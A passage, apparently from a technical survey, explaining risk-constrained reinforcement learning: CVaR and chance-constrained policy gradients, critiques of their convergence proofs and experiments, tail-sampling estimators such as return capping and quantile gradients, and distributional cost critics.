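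∇L in θ = E[ ∇log p(τ) ( G + λ (J − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) ) ]

Because ν is a separate variable, the quantity in the inner brackets doesn't depend on θ. The other two slopes need no trick:

slope in ν = λ ( 1 − P(J ≥ ν) / (1 − α) )

slope in λ = ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − d

When some runs have a cost of exactly ν, the score has a corner at ν, and any value between the slopes on its two sides can be used as the gradient. The formula above uses the left-hand slope.

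### The trajectory algorithm

One iteration has four steps.

1. Run the current policy N times and record G, J and ∇log p(τ) for each run.
2. Estimate the slope in ν from the fraction of runs with J ≥ ν, and move ν against it.
3. Estimate the slope in θ by averaging over the runs, and move θ against it.
4. Estimate the slope in λ from the average excess, and move λ along it.

If an update takes a variable outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point in that range. The range for λ is 0 to a cap. If λ settles at the cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues.

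Suppose α = 0.95, ν = 3, λ = 2 and the cost limit is d = 3. Out of 100 runs, 8 have costs above 3, by a total of 4, and none has a cost of exactly 3. The estimated slope in ν is 2 × (1 − 0.08 / 0.05) = −1.2. Gradient descent therefore raises ν, which is correct because more than 5% of the runs lie above the current threshold. The estimated slope in λ is 3 + 0.04 / 0.05 − 3 = 0.8, so gradient ascent raises λ too. With step sizes of 0.1 for ν and 0.001 for λ, the new values are ν = 3.12 and λ = 2.0008.

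The eight runs exceed the threshold by 0.5 on average. The policy update treats a run with that excess as having an extra cost of 2 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 20, so it makes the actions in that run less likely. No choice of ν could remove the violation in this sample, because a VaR above 3 implies a CVaR above 3.

Chow and colleagues update ν fastest, θ more slowly and λ slowest. Each step size shrinks over time, but the steps must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. The first condition keeps the algorithm from stalling, and the second averages out the sampling noise. The step for θ must also become negligible compared with the step for ν, and the step for λ negligible compared with the step for θ. Steps of k⁻⁰·⁶, k⁻⁰·⁸ and k⁻¹ for ν, θ and λ at iteration k meet these conditions. At iteration 10,000, the step for ν is about 40 times the step for λ.

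Because the threshold ν is updated fastest and the multiplier λ slowest, ν approaches the VaR of a nearly fixed policy, and the policy parameters θ improve against a nearly constant λ. By the time λ has changed noticeably, ν and θ have settled again, so the gradient used to update λ is close to the true violation, CVaR(J) − d. If λ were updated fastest, it would respond to violations that the policy had not yet had time to correct.

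The slope for ν contains the factor λ, so the threshold stops moving when λ = 0. This does no lasting harm, because an outdated threshold can only overstate the CVaR, and if the overstated value exceeds d, λ rises and ν starts to move again.

Sampling noise is a more practical difficulty. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the direct policy update as fragile in practice. Its method still updates ν and λ using sampled slopes, but updates the policy with a version of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data.

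### The chance-constrained version

For a chance constraint, the limit d takes the place of the threshold, and an indicator replaces the excess. The indicator 1{J ≥ d} equals 1 if the run reaches the limit and 0 otherwise. The slopes are

∇L in θ = E[ ∇log p(τ) ( G + λ 1{J ≥ d} ) ]

slope in λ = P(J ≥ d) − δ

There is no ν to update, so two timescales are enough, with the policy updated faster than λ. In the sample above, with δ = 0.05, the gradient with respect to λ is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. Each of the eight runs that exceeded the limit has the same penalty of 2 added to its cost, however far it went over.

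### Learning within a run

The trajectory algorithm updates only after a complete run, and its estimates become noisier as runs lengthen. Actor-critic methods can update after every step. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate V(x, s) of the expected future score from state x with remaining budget s. The augmented state (x, s) keeps track of the cost so far. Chow and colleagues use a linear critic, which is a weighted sum of fixed features of x and s.

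After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error

error = step cost + γ V(x′, s′) − V(x, s)

where the step cost includes the final charge for overshooting the budget. A positive error means that the step turned out worse than the critic predicted. The critic raises its estimate for (x, s), and the actor makes the action it took less likely. The critic learns at the fastest speed of all, followed by ν, θ and λ.

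The threshold is awkward to update within a run, because nobody knows whether J will exceed ν until the end. One version simply waits and updates ν after each complete run. The other uses a finite difference. The critic's value at the starting state with budget ν already estimates E[G] + λE[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α), so comparing two nearby budgets gives the slope:

slope in ν ≈ λ + ( V(x₀, ν + Δ) − V(x₀, ν − Δ) ) / (2Δ)

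With λ = 2 and Δ = 0.1, critic values of 7.28 at a budget of 3.1 and 7.92 at 2.9 give a slope of 2 − 0.64 / 0.2 = −1.2, the same as in the worked update. This version is faster but relies on the critic being accurate at budgets slightly above and below the current run's starting budget. The 2014 paper also included a version with a second learned value function for the constraint. Chow and colleagues dropped it because it added approximation error and slowed convergence.

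### What the theorems prove

According to the theorems, the CVaR and chance-constrained trajectory algorithms both converge with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The theorems assume bounded run lengths, action probabilities that vary smoothly with θ, the step sizes described above, and strict feasibility, meaning that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit. They give no convergence rate, so a user can't determine from them how many runs are enough.

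The actor-critic theorems also require the critic's error to vanish, and in the finite-difference version it must vanish faster than Δ. A linear critic with fixed features generally can't achieve this unless the features can represent the true values exactly. If an error remains, the policy settles where the critic's approximate slope is zero, which may not be a local optimum.

In the discounted case, the theorem also requires samples from the discounted occupation measure, which weights the state at step k in proportion to γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, step 20 gets about 36% of the weight of the first step. An agent that follows its policy visits every step of a run equally often, so its samples don't have this weighting. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and leave a proof for samples collected this way to future work.

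### From a stationary point to a saddle point

The first half of the convergence proof shows that the updates to θ and ν follow continuous-time gradient descent and converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The second half is an argument that this point is a local minimum of the Lagrangian for the final λ, and so forms a local saddle point together with λ. If the point also satisfies the risk constraint, the policy is locally optimal for the constrained problem.

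The argument for a local minimum is circular. Chow and colleagues suppose that the resting point is not a local minimum, so some nearby point has a lower score. They start the flow there and conclude that it must return to the resting point, which is a contradiction because the flow never increases the score. But the flow is guaranteed to return only if the resting point is already a local minimum. On the surface x² − y², the origin is stationary, but a flow that starts at y = 0.1 moves away from it and never returns.

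In practice, noise tends to push an algorithm off such points. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves that, for smooth functions and small fixed steps, only a negligible set of starting points leads to a strictly unstable point. In that analysis the maximising variable updates faster, the reverse of the order here, and the result does not cover regions where the slope is nearly zero.

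A more serious problem is that a local saddle point may not exist. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) gives the example −x² + xy, which is linear in y just as the Lagrangian is linear in λ. The maximum over y is infinite unless x = 0, so x = 0 is the minimax solution. But the function is concave in x for every fixed y, so gradient descent on x moves away from that solution.

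The same thing can happen in a small MDP. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section takes the shortcut at each of its two junctions with the same probability p, which training can set anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. A trip lasts 9 minutes if the robot takes both shortcuts and 10 minutes otherwise. At most 19% of trips may include any shortcut at all. The mean time is 10 − p² and the violation probability is 1 − (1 − p)², so the best permitted value is p = 0.1. The Lagrangian is

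10 − p² + λ (2p − p² − 0.19)

The score's second derivative in p is −2 − 2λ, which is negative for every λ ≥ 0. The score therefore has no local minimum strictly between 0.01 and 0.99, and gradient descent drives p to one end. At p = 0.99 the limit is violated, so λ rises. Once λ passes 99, p drops to 0.01. The limit then holds with slack, so λ falls to about 0.01 and p climbs back to 0.99. If the cap on λ is above 99, this cycle never ends. The example satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem for chance constraints, so those assumptions are not sufficient for the theorem's conclusion.

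The proof also assumes that the settled threshold ν is a Lipschitz function of θ, meaning that small changes in the policy cause proportionately small changes in its VaR. But in a finite MDP with bounded runs, J has finitely many possible values, so the VaR either stays constant or jumps. This gap in the proof looks easier to repair, because the CVaR changes continuously.

A local saddle point of this Lagrangian, where one exists, gives a locally optimal policy for the original problem, so Lee and colleagues are too harsh when they object that nobody has shown a meaningful relation between the two. But the robot example supports a milder objection, that solving the Lagrangian problem can fail to solve the original one.

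Later analyses of related algorithms either prove weaker results or make stronger assumptions. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) covers smooth problems that are concave in the maximising variable, including those that are linear in it. It proves that a two-speed method finds an ε-stationary point within a number of sampled gradients proportional to ε⁻⁸, but does not claim that this point is a local minimum. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes gradient domination, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal objective value. It also assumes that a saddle point exists, and notes that other work guarantees this through strict feasibility and a policy class containing every Markov policy.

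The robot uses the same probability for both shortcuts, so its policy does not meet the second requirement. If the policy could depend on whether the robot had taken the first shortcut, the robot would take both shortcuts in 19% of trips and neither in the rest, saving an average of 0.19 minutes per trip instead of 0.01.

### The optimal stopping experiment

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to purchase. The price starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and each run lasts at most 20 steps. The objective and the constraint use the same total cost, with a limit of 3 at α = 0.95. They used 500,000 sample trajectories and evaluated each finished policy on 10,000 further runs.

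| Method | Constraint | Mean | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, finite difference for ν | CVaR | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
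| Actor-critic, ν updated after each run | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Both unconstrained policies exceed the limit, and all five constrained policies satisfy the constraint they were trained with. The last row shows how the two constraints differ. Its VaR of 2.3 is well within the limit, but its CVaR is 4.006.

Under the CVaR constraint, the actor-critic policies have a mean cost about a third lower than the trajectory method's 1.997. Access to the remaining budget, which only the actor-critic policies have, does not explain the difference. A buyer who is still waiting has paid 0.1 per step, so the time already determines the accumulated cost.

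The printed problem description also can't be right. It sets the purchase cost to the larger of the current price and 5, so every run would cost more than 3 even after discounting. Using the smaller of the two would fit the description of 5 as a maximum, but then a buyer who purchases immediately would pay exactly 1, which meets the limit in every run and is less than the mean cost of all seven learned policies. The experiment is good evidence that the constraint shortens the tail of high costs, but not that the algorithms find good policies.

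### Can mixing remove the slack?

The CVaR-constrained policies stay well below the limit of 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this slack to local optimality and note that earlier experiments by others had the same problem. But under their saddle-point condition, λ must be zero when the constraint is slack, so the policy must be a local minimum of the mean cost alone. Their explanation therefore requires the trajectory method to have stopped at a local minimum with a mean of 1.997, even though the same method reached 1.177 without the constraint. λ may instead have still been falling when training stopped.

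They suggest combining the risk-neutral policy with the cautious one so that the CVaR exactly matches the limit and the mean falls, and they justify this by the convexity of CVaR. This works if the agent picks one of the two policies at random before each run and follows it throughout. As the share of risk-neutral runs grows from 0 to 1, the mean falls steadily and the CVaR moves continuously from 2.000 to 4.464, so it equals the limit of 3 at some share in between.

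This justification is wrong, however, because the CVaR of a mixture of policies is higher than the weighted average of their CVaRs, as the previous section showed. A linear calculation would allow the risk-neutral policy in 41% of runs, for a mean of 1.66, but the largest share that meets the constraint may be smaller. The risk-neutral policy's mean and standard deviation imply that its expected excess over 2 is at most 0.261, whatever the shape of its distribution. With the threshold at 2, using this policy in a share q of runs therefore gives a CVaR of at most 2 + 0.261q / 0.05, so a share of 19% is guaranteed to be safe. The best mixture thus has a mean between 1.66 and 1.84, which is worse than the 1.326 of the better actor-critic policy. The guarantee does not apply to averaging the two policies' parameters or their action probabilities in each state.

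### The advertising experiment

The second test used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 15 visits, the agent receives 31 numbers describing the user and chooses one of four classes of advertisement. The return is the discounted number of clicks, with γ = 0.98. Chow and colleagues used one million sample trajectories. Their constraint requires the average return in the worst 5% of cases to be at least 0.12. Higher numbers are better in this table, except for the standard deviation.

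| Method | Constraint | Mean return | Standard deviation | Reported VaR | Reported CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 0.396 | 1.898 | 1.000 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 0.287 | 0.914 | 1.795 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic | none | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 0.253 | 0.634 | 1.890 | 0.137 |

The figures reported by Chow and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the constrained methods secure a minimum revenue in the worst case. A single click adds at least 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75 to the return. One policy has a mean return of 0.287, so at most 38% of its users can have clicked, and the worst 5% of its returns are all zero. The worst 5% are also all zero for the other three policies.

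The reported numbers do fit if CVaR is the average over the lowest 95% of returns and VaR is the 95th percentile. The unconstrained actor-critic policy's VaR and CVaR of zero then mean that all the clicks came from at most 5% of users. On this reading, the constraint spread clicks over more users and lowered the total by a quarter to a half. Spreading clicks could be a sensible commercial aim, but it doesn't protect against the worst outcomes.

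### Learning from one continuing run

All of these algorithms depend on runs that end and restart. A power grid or a factory operates continuously, and its operator may care more about the cost of a typical bad hour than about the total cost. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. Like other per-step measures, this one is the same whether the bad hours are isolated or consecutive, provided their number is the same.

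Their method keeps a table of action values Q(x, a) and makes three updates after every step of one uninterrupted run. The first adjusts the threshold:

ν ← ν + step size × ( α − 1{cost ≤ ν} )

At α = 0.9, the first update raises ν by 0.9 of a step when a cost is above ν and lowers it by 0.1 of a step otherwise. These changes balance when a tenth of the costs lie above ν. The second update is a form of Q-learning in which the step cost is ν + (cost − ν)⁺ / (1 − α). It subtracts the lowest Q value at a fixed reference state to keep the Q values from growing without limit. The third update shifts the policy slightly towards the action with the lowest Q value, while leaving every action a small probability that shrinks over time.

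Switching immediately to the action that currently looks best would abruptly change the long-run distribution of costs, and with it the VaR that the first update is meant to track. The policy therefore changes more slowly than ν. With the step sizes for which Wang and colleagues verify their conditions, the Q values change faster than both.

They prove that ν and the Q values track the correct targets for the current policy, even while the policy keeps changing and the agent tries some actions less and less often. Their guarantee for the policy itself is weaker. A policy that comes close enough to a suitable deterministic policy late enough in training converges to that deterministic policy, which is locally optimal, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the policy ever comes that close. The tracking result for the Q values also requires a reference state in which the system spends more than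 half its time under every policy, which is a severe restriction for a system with many states.

In a two-state model that satisfies all these conditions, the final lowest-Q policy was optimal in each of 30 trials of a million steps. Its CVaR was 0.730, compared with 2.210 for the initial choice of actions. In a machine-replacement problem that violates the reference-state condition, the method still ended at the best deterministic policy in all 30 trials for each of two cost distributions. A competing method, published by Rojas and Lee in 2025, did so in 28 trials for one distribution and 29 for the other. The initial table already favoured the best policy in this test, but both methods succeeded in every trial when Wang and colleagues repeated it from three other starting tables.

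An energy-storage problem with discrete costs gave similar results. After 5,000 or 10,000 initial steps of learning at random, all 30 trials reached the best CVaR of 18.41. After 2,000 such steps, one trial ended at 19.12. The policy with the lowest CVaR also had the lowest mean cost, so this test doesn't show whether the method handles a conflict between the two.

Wang and colleagues extend the tracking and local convergence results to a weighted sum of CVaR and mean cost, but the user has to fix the weight in advance. To enforce a stated limit, the method would also have to update the weight, as the earlier algorithms update λ, and the paper's proofs don't cover this.

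## Estimating gradients from rare bad trajectories

The gradients in the previous section are averages over sampled runs, but most runs contribute nothing to the part that concerns risk. Only runs whose cost J exceeds the threshold ν count towards a CVaR limit, and only runs whose cost reaches the limit d count towards a chance constraint. When these outcomes are rarer, fewer sampled runs help estimate this part of the gradient.

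### How many runs are enough

At α = 0.95, a batch of 100 runs contains about five from the worst 5%. At α = 0.999, the probability that none of the 100 runs falls in the worst 0.1% is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so most updates would include no runs from the tail.

Estimating a probability p from N runs gives a relative standard error of √((1 − p) / (pN)). For p = 0.001, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100,000 runs. Those runs give one estimate for one fixed policy, and a learning algorithm changes the policy after every batch.

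The CVaR gradient divides each excess by 1 − α, so a unit of excess counts 20 times at α = 0.95 and 1,000 times at α = 0.999. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that sampling runs only from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most 1 − α of the original, which is at least a twentyfold reduction at α = 0.95.

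### The sampling estimator

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, introduced the estimator that later papers use as their baseline. Stated for costs, it sorts the N runs of a batch and sets ν̂ to the cost of the k-th worst run, where k is (1 − α)N rounded up. The estimated slope of the CVaR is

Σ (Jᵢ − ν̂)⁺ ∇log p(τᵢ) / ((1 − α)N)

This is the risk part of the earlier gradient, except that the algorithm takes a new threshold from each batch. It no longer adjusts ν slowly, so it needs only one step size.

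Tamar and colleagues show that applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs, without subtracting ν̂, can give a result that points in the wrong direction. Suppose J has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean θ, and α = 0.5. Raising θ by one unit raises the CVaR by one unit, so the true slope is 1. Without ν̂, the formula gives about 1 + 0.8θ, which is negative when θ is below −1.25. The error arises because changing θ also changes which runs belong to the tail. Subtracting ν corrects this by giving no weight to a run at the edge of the tail, where J = ν, so it no longer matters on which side of the edge that run falls.

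The estimator is biased because the same batch determines both the threshold and the excesses. For a batch of N runs, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the convergence proof requires batches that keep growing. With a step size of 1/i at iteration i, a batch of (log i)⁴ runs is enough, or about 7,200 runs at iteration 10,000.

In small batches, few or no runs may also affect the estimate. The k-th worst run has an excess of zero by construction, so at α = 0.95 at most four runs in a batch of 100 contribute. At α = 0.999, k is 1 and the estimate is zero in every batch of that size.

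Tamar and colleagues tested the method on the video game Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. With α = 0.95 and 1,000 games per update, their policy had a higher average score over its worst 5% of games than one trained with a standard policy gradient, but a lower average over all games. The risk-averse policy was less likely to leave deep gaps between columns, which earn extra points if the right piece arrives but raise the stack until then.

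### When the tail is flat

More data does not help if the worst outcomes are all equally bad. Suppose 25% of runs have the maximum cost of 32 and α = 0.95. The worst 5% all have a cost of 32, so ν̂ = 32 and every excess is zero. The true gradient is also zero, because a small change in the policy still leaves more than 5% of runs at the maximum. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. They call the estimator's failure to use the better runs blindness to success.

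They also show that if a fraction b > 1 − α of runs has the maximum cost, the probability of receiving any useful signal in n updates of N runs each is at most n exp(−2N(b − (1 − α))²). For b = 0.25, α = 0.95 and N = 400, this is below one in ten million after a million updates.

The paper's main example is a maze with a short path through a guarded zone and a longer path around it. A guard is present in 20% of runs and adds a random cost that averages 32. Each step adds 1, up to a total of 32. The short path has the lower mean cost, but the long path has the lower CVaR at α = 0.95.

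With the standard estimator, the policy first learned to avoid the guard, and the share of runs that took the long path rose from about 10% to as much as 50%. None of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the policy update never used them. By the 30th batch, about 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the goal, and nearly all learning had stopped.

### Sampling bad conditions more often

Importance sampling makes rare outcomes common in the simulator and corrects for this by weighting each run by its true probability divided by its probability in the modified simulator. If a failure has a true probability of 0.001 and the modified simulator produces it in 10% of runs, each failure has a weight of 0.01. Estimating the failure's probability to within 10% then takes 900 runs instead of 100,000.

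That calculation assumes every failure has the same weight, but a run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Twenty ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 can multiply to anything from about 0.01 to 87, so a few heavily weighted runs can dominate a batch. With exact weights, importance sampling adds no bias to an ordinary average, but it can increase the variance if the modified simulator is poorly chosen.

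Tamar and colleagues used importance sampling for Tetris at α = 0.99 with only 200 games per update, and training converged more than twice as fast as without it. They had to design the modified game by hand, a step that Greenberg and colleagues automated with the cross-entropy method. Their approach requires conditions that the experimenter can control, such as the probability that the maze has a guard. After each batch, the sampler shifts its distribution towards the conditions in which the runs with the highest costs occurred. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, so that the sampler can detect whether different conditions have become dangerous.

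To get past a flat tail, they combined this with a risk level that tightens gradually. Training starts with a tail fraction of 1, which makes the objective the mean cost. The fraction then falls linearly, reaching its target after 80% of the updates. This deliberately biases the gradients towards the mean until the fraction reaches its target. The experiments also restricted the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5, which introduces a second bias. That bias can last until the end of training, and the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

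In the maze, the policy learned the long path only when the gradually tightened risk level and the sampler were used together. With the tightened risk level alone, the policy had already settled on the short path by the time caution mattered. The sampler alone suffered from the same blindness as the standard estimator.

One experiment used a driving game and a tail fraction of 1%. The agent follows another car, whose driver brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so about 4% of runs include hard braking. The combined method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR estimator did worse than a method that ignored risk.

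### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Many systems don't let an experimenter choose the conditions. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) changes the policy instead. In each state, the agent follows an adjustable policy with probability w, which can differ between states, and a risk-neutral policy otherwise. The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy and w. A separate algorithm trains the risk-neutral policy on stored runs, including the good ones that the CVaR gradient ignores.

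The risk-neutral part brings the agent to its goal early in training, which adds variation to the flat tail of returns. The approach assumes that caution is needed in only some states. This biases the search towards risk-neutral behaviour but does not rule out any policy, since w can be 1 everywhere.

In the original experiments, the mixture learned the safe path through a maze where the standard estimator's gradient was zero most of the time, though Luo and colleagues had supplied the optimal risk-neutral policy. In two simulated walking tasks with a region of noisy rewards, agents trained with the standard estimator stayed near the starting point, while those trained with the mixture moved away from the noise. On the driving game at α = 0.95, the mixture performed nearly as well as the cross-entropy method without any control over the other car. But in a lunar landing task, the mixture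 did poorly with a risk-neutral network that was trained in advance and then frozen, possibly because the network had seen few states along the cautious route.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In 2025, the mixture reverted to the risk-neutral policy on a version of the landing task in which the risky side gave a higher average reward. In 2026, the mixture performed only marginally better than the standard estimator on the version without that extra reward, in tests led by the same first author.

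### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but caps its total return. In terms of costs, it replaces J with the larger of J and the threshold ν, so all runs with costs below ν count as equally good.

If ν is the VaR of the best policy, a policy that minimises the average of these modified costs also minimises CVaR. This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because the larger of J and ν equals ν + (J − ν)⁺. Capping therefore solves the fixed-threshold problem from the section on the augmented state, where the excess (J − ν)⁺ can also be divided among the steps of a run.

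Capping does not change the expected gradient for a given ν, because adding a constant to every cost leaves that gradient the same. The gain comes from comparing each run with the average. Suppose 19 of 20 runs cost no more than ν and one exceeds it by 10. The standard estimator would use only the bad run. The average excess is 0.5, so the bad run is 9.5 worse than average and each good run is 0.5 better. Using these differences, the update also makes the actions in the good runs more likely.

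The right threshold is unknown, so Mead and colleagues move ν part of the way towards the sample VaR after each batch. They also set an upper bound on ν, usually just below the cost of a policy that does nothing. In their version of the maze, a run that never reaches the goal costs 161 and the bound is 151. Such a run therefore always exceeds ν by at least 10, even when every run in the tail has the same cost. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid bound, but setting the bound below that CVaR risks excluding the correct threshold.

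A wrong threshold ν biases the objective, and moving ν towards the VaR does not always correct the bias. In the two-step example from the section on the augmented state, a procedure that starts at ν = 5 moves to ν = 4 and keeps the same poor policy as the small-step search described there.

The maze results show the benefit clearly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) restricted to the worst 5% of runs served as an additional baseline.

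| Method | Runs of training | Long path | Short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR estimator | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst 5% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a smaller maze with discrete positions, PPO on the tail also found the long path every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps. On a road-navigation task, the two methods performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO trials failed.

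The method is sensitive to the bound on ν. In both mazes, setting the bound to the theoretically correct VaR made the policy settle on the short path. Mead and colleagues suggest that a looser bound makes path length irrelevant at first, which gives the policy time to discover the long path. In the landing task, the do-nothing bound was unreliable, so they had to use the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

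### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels in the tail. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this identity to estimate the same quantity in two ways:

(1 − ω) CVaR(J) + ω (average VaR over the tail)

The two terms are equal for any policy, so the weight ω affects only how the algorithm estimates the gradient, not the objective. The CVaR term uses the standard estimator. The VaR term builds on Hau and colleagues' recursion for percentiles, which lets the algorithm learn from each step of every run.

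The algorithm starts each run by drawing a target level at random from the tail. A critic predicts the percentiles of the remaining cost in each state, and the algorithm updates the level as costs arrive. An action receives credit if the probability that it keeps the total cost within the target is higher than the current level. For example, if the level is 0.9 and the probability is 0.95, the credit is 0.05.

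This policy depends only on the current state, and Luo and Delage leave open whether the VaR update converges to the right policy in that case. As a safeguard, they let ω decay towards zero, which returns the algorithm to the standard estimator. A flat tail also makes the true gradient of both terms zero, so the algorithm can escape it only through the difference between the VaR update and the true gradient.

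They compared the method with the standard estimator, the mixture, return capping, and a method by Kim and Min (2024) that predicts whether a run will end in the tail. Each method collected 20 runs per update, and each result is an average over ten trials.

- In a maze with a tail fraction of 0.1, the new method quickly learned the safe path. Return capping earned high rewards but did not find the safe path in every trial. The standard estimator and the predictive method failed.
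- In the landing task with a tail fraction of 0.2, only the new method landed on the safe side almost every time.
- In a task of balancing a pole with the same tail fraction, return capping and the predictive method kept the pole up but did not consistently avoid the noisy region. The new method did both.

The new method had the best CVaR in both the landing and balancing tasks, but the comparison favours it in some respects. In the maze, return capping used the VaR of the optimal policy, which had worked badly in the earlier mazes. With 20 runs and a tail fraction of 0.1, the standard estimator has at most one run with a positive excess per update under the sampling formula. The noise in the landing and balancing tasks averages zero, so avoiding it need not reduce the mean reward. Only the maze required the agent to give up some average reward for safety.

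### From an objective to a constraint

All of these experiments minimise CVaR itself rather than limiting it while optimising something else. Tamar and colleagues call the extension to constraints straightforward because the gradient of the CVaR is the main ingredient. That holds for updating the policy at a fixed multiplier λ, but updating λ also requires an accurate estimate of the CVaR's value.

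A bias that only rescales the gradient does little harm when CVaR is the whole objective, but a similar bias in a constraint can change the effective limit. In the importance-sampling example, clipping the weight of each failure from 0.01 to 0.2 would raise the estimated failure probability from 0.001 to 0.02. If the allowed probability were 0.01, λ would keep rising even though the policy was well within its limit. The update of λ should therefore use unclipped weights or a separate set of ordinary runs.

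Ordinary runs contain too few violations to update the Lagrange multiplier λ reliably. Suppose the allowed violation probability is 0.001 and the true one is 0.002. About 82% of batches of 100 runs contain no violation, and each of these lowers λ even though it should rise. The other batches raise λ by more, so the average change is correct, but the step size must be small enough to average over many batches.

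Schedules also become harder to set. If the algorithm tightens the constraint's risk level gradually, it limits only the mean at first, and λ may fall to zero before the real limit takes effect. If it instead updates λ using the final risk level from the start, λ may grow large while the policy update still depends mostly on the mean. The weight ω on the quantile gradients has a similar problem, because λ may rise only after ω has decayed.

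A flat tail no longer stops all learning, since the gradient of the expected cost E[G] remains. Lowering the mean may be enough to escape the flat tail when G and J are the same cost, but it may not be when G is travel time and J is damage. If the tail stays flat while the CVaR is above its limit, λ keeps rising but multiplies a gradient of zero. Once the tail spreads out, the large λ magnifies the sampling noise. At λ = 50 and α = 0.95, one unit of excess in J counts as much as 1,000 units of G.

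Return capping seems the easiest of these methods to adapt. The designer would apply the threshold to J alone and leave G unchanged. As before, a wrong ν could only make the constraint stricter, apart from sampling error. Capping does not help with a chance constraint, because every run that reaches d already receives the same penalty. Importance sampling works unchanged for chance constraints, and quantile estimates suit the equivalent limit on VaR.

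## Neural networks that learn the distribution of costs

The estimators in the previous section mostly learn from the total costs of complete runs. A distributional critic is a network that predicts the whole distribution of remaining cost from each state, and it can be updated after every step. If the prediction is accurate, VaR and CVaR can be computed from it without a large batch of complete runs. The network still needs bad outcomes in its training data before it can predict them, but it can combine information from parts of different runs.

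### Learning percentiles from single steps

A common design takes a state x and an action a and outputs N numbers, Z₁ to Z_N, which estimate evenly spaced percentiles of the remaining cost. Training requires samples of that cost, and the critic builds them from single steps:

y = D(x, a) + γ Zⱼ(x′, a′)

Here x′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and Zⱼ is any one of the outputs for that pair. The quantile loss for a prediction z at level τ is

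loss = τ (y − z) if y ≥ z, and (1 − τ)(z − y) if y < z

At τ = 0.95, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.95, and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.05. Raising the prediction z reduces the loss on samples above z and increases it on samples below it. The two effects balance when 95% of the samples lie below z, so the loss is lowest at the 95th percentile.

VaR is then the output at level α, and CVaR is the average of the outputs above it. The number of outputs limits how far into the tail this works. With 16 outputs, each represents 6.25% of the distribution, so a single output represents the whole tail at α = 0.95. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) avoids the fixed grid by using an implicit quantile network, which takes the quantile level τ as an extra input. It estimates CVaR by averaging the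 network's outputs at random levels above α.

Most implementations also replace the corner of the loss with a parabola for errors smaller than some width, to make training smoother. Yang and colleagues warn that the parabola can bias the predicted distribution. For example, suppose the width is 1 and the remaining cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The true 95th percentile is 1, but the smoothed loss is lowest at 0.68, and the CVaR at α = 0.95 comes out as 0.82 instead of 1. The bias matters less when costs are large compared with the width.

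### The Gaussian critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, used a simpler critic with two outputs, the mean Q and the variance V of the remaining cost. WCSAC stands for worst-case soft actor-critic. It builds on soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy. Both outputs have Bellman equations, because the mean of the squared cost satisfies

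E[J²] = E[ D² + 2γ D J′ + γ² J′² ]

where J′ is the remaining cost after the step. If the remaining cost has a normal distribution, its CVaR is

CVaR = Q + √V φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

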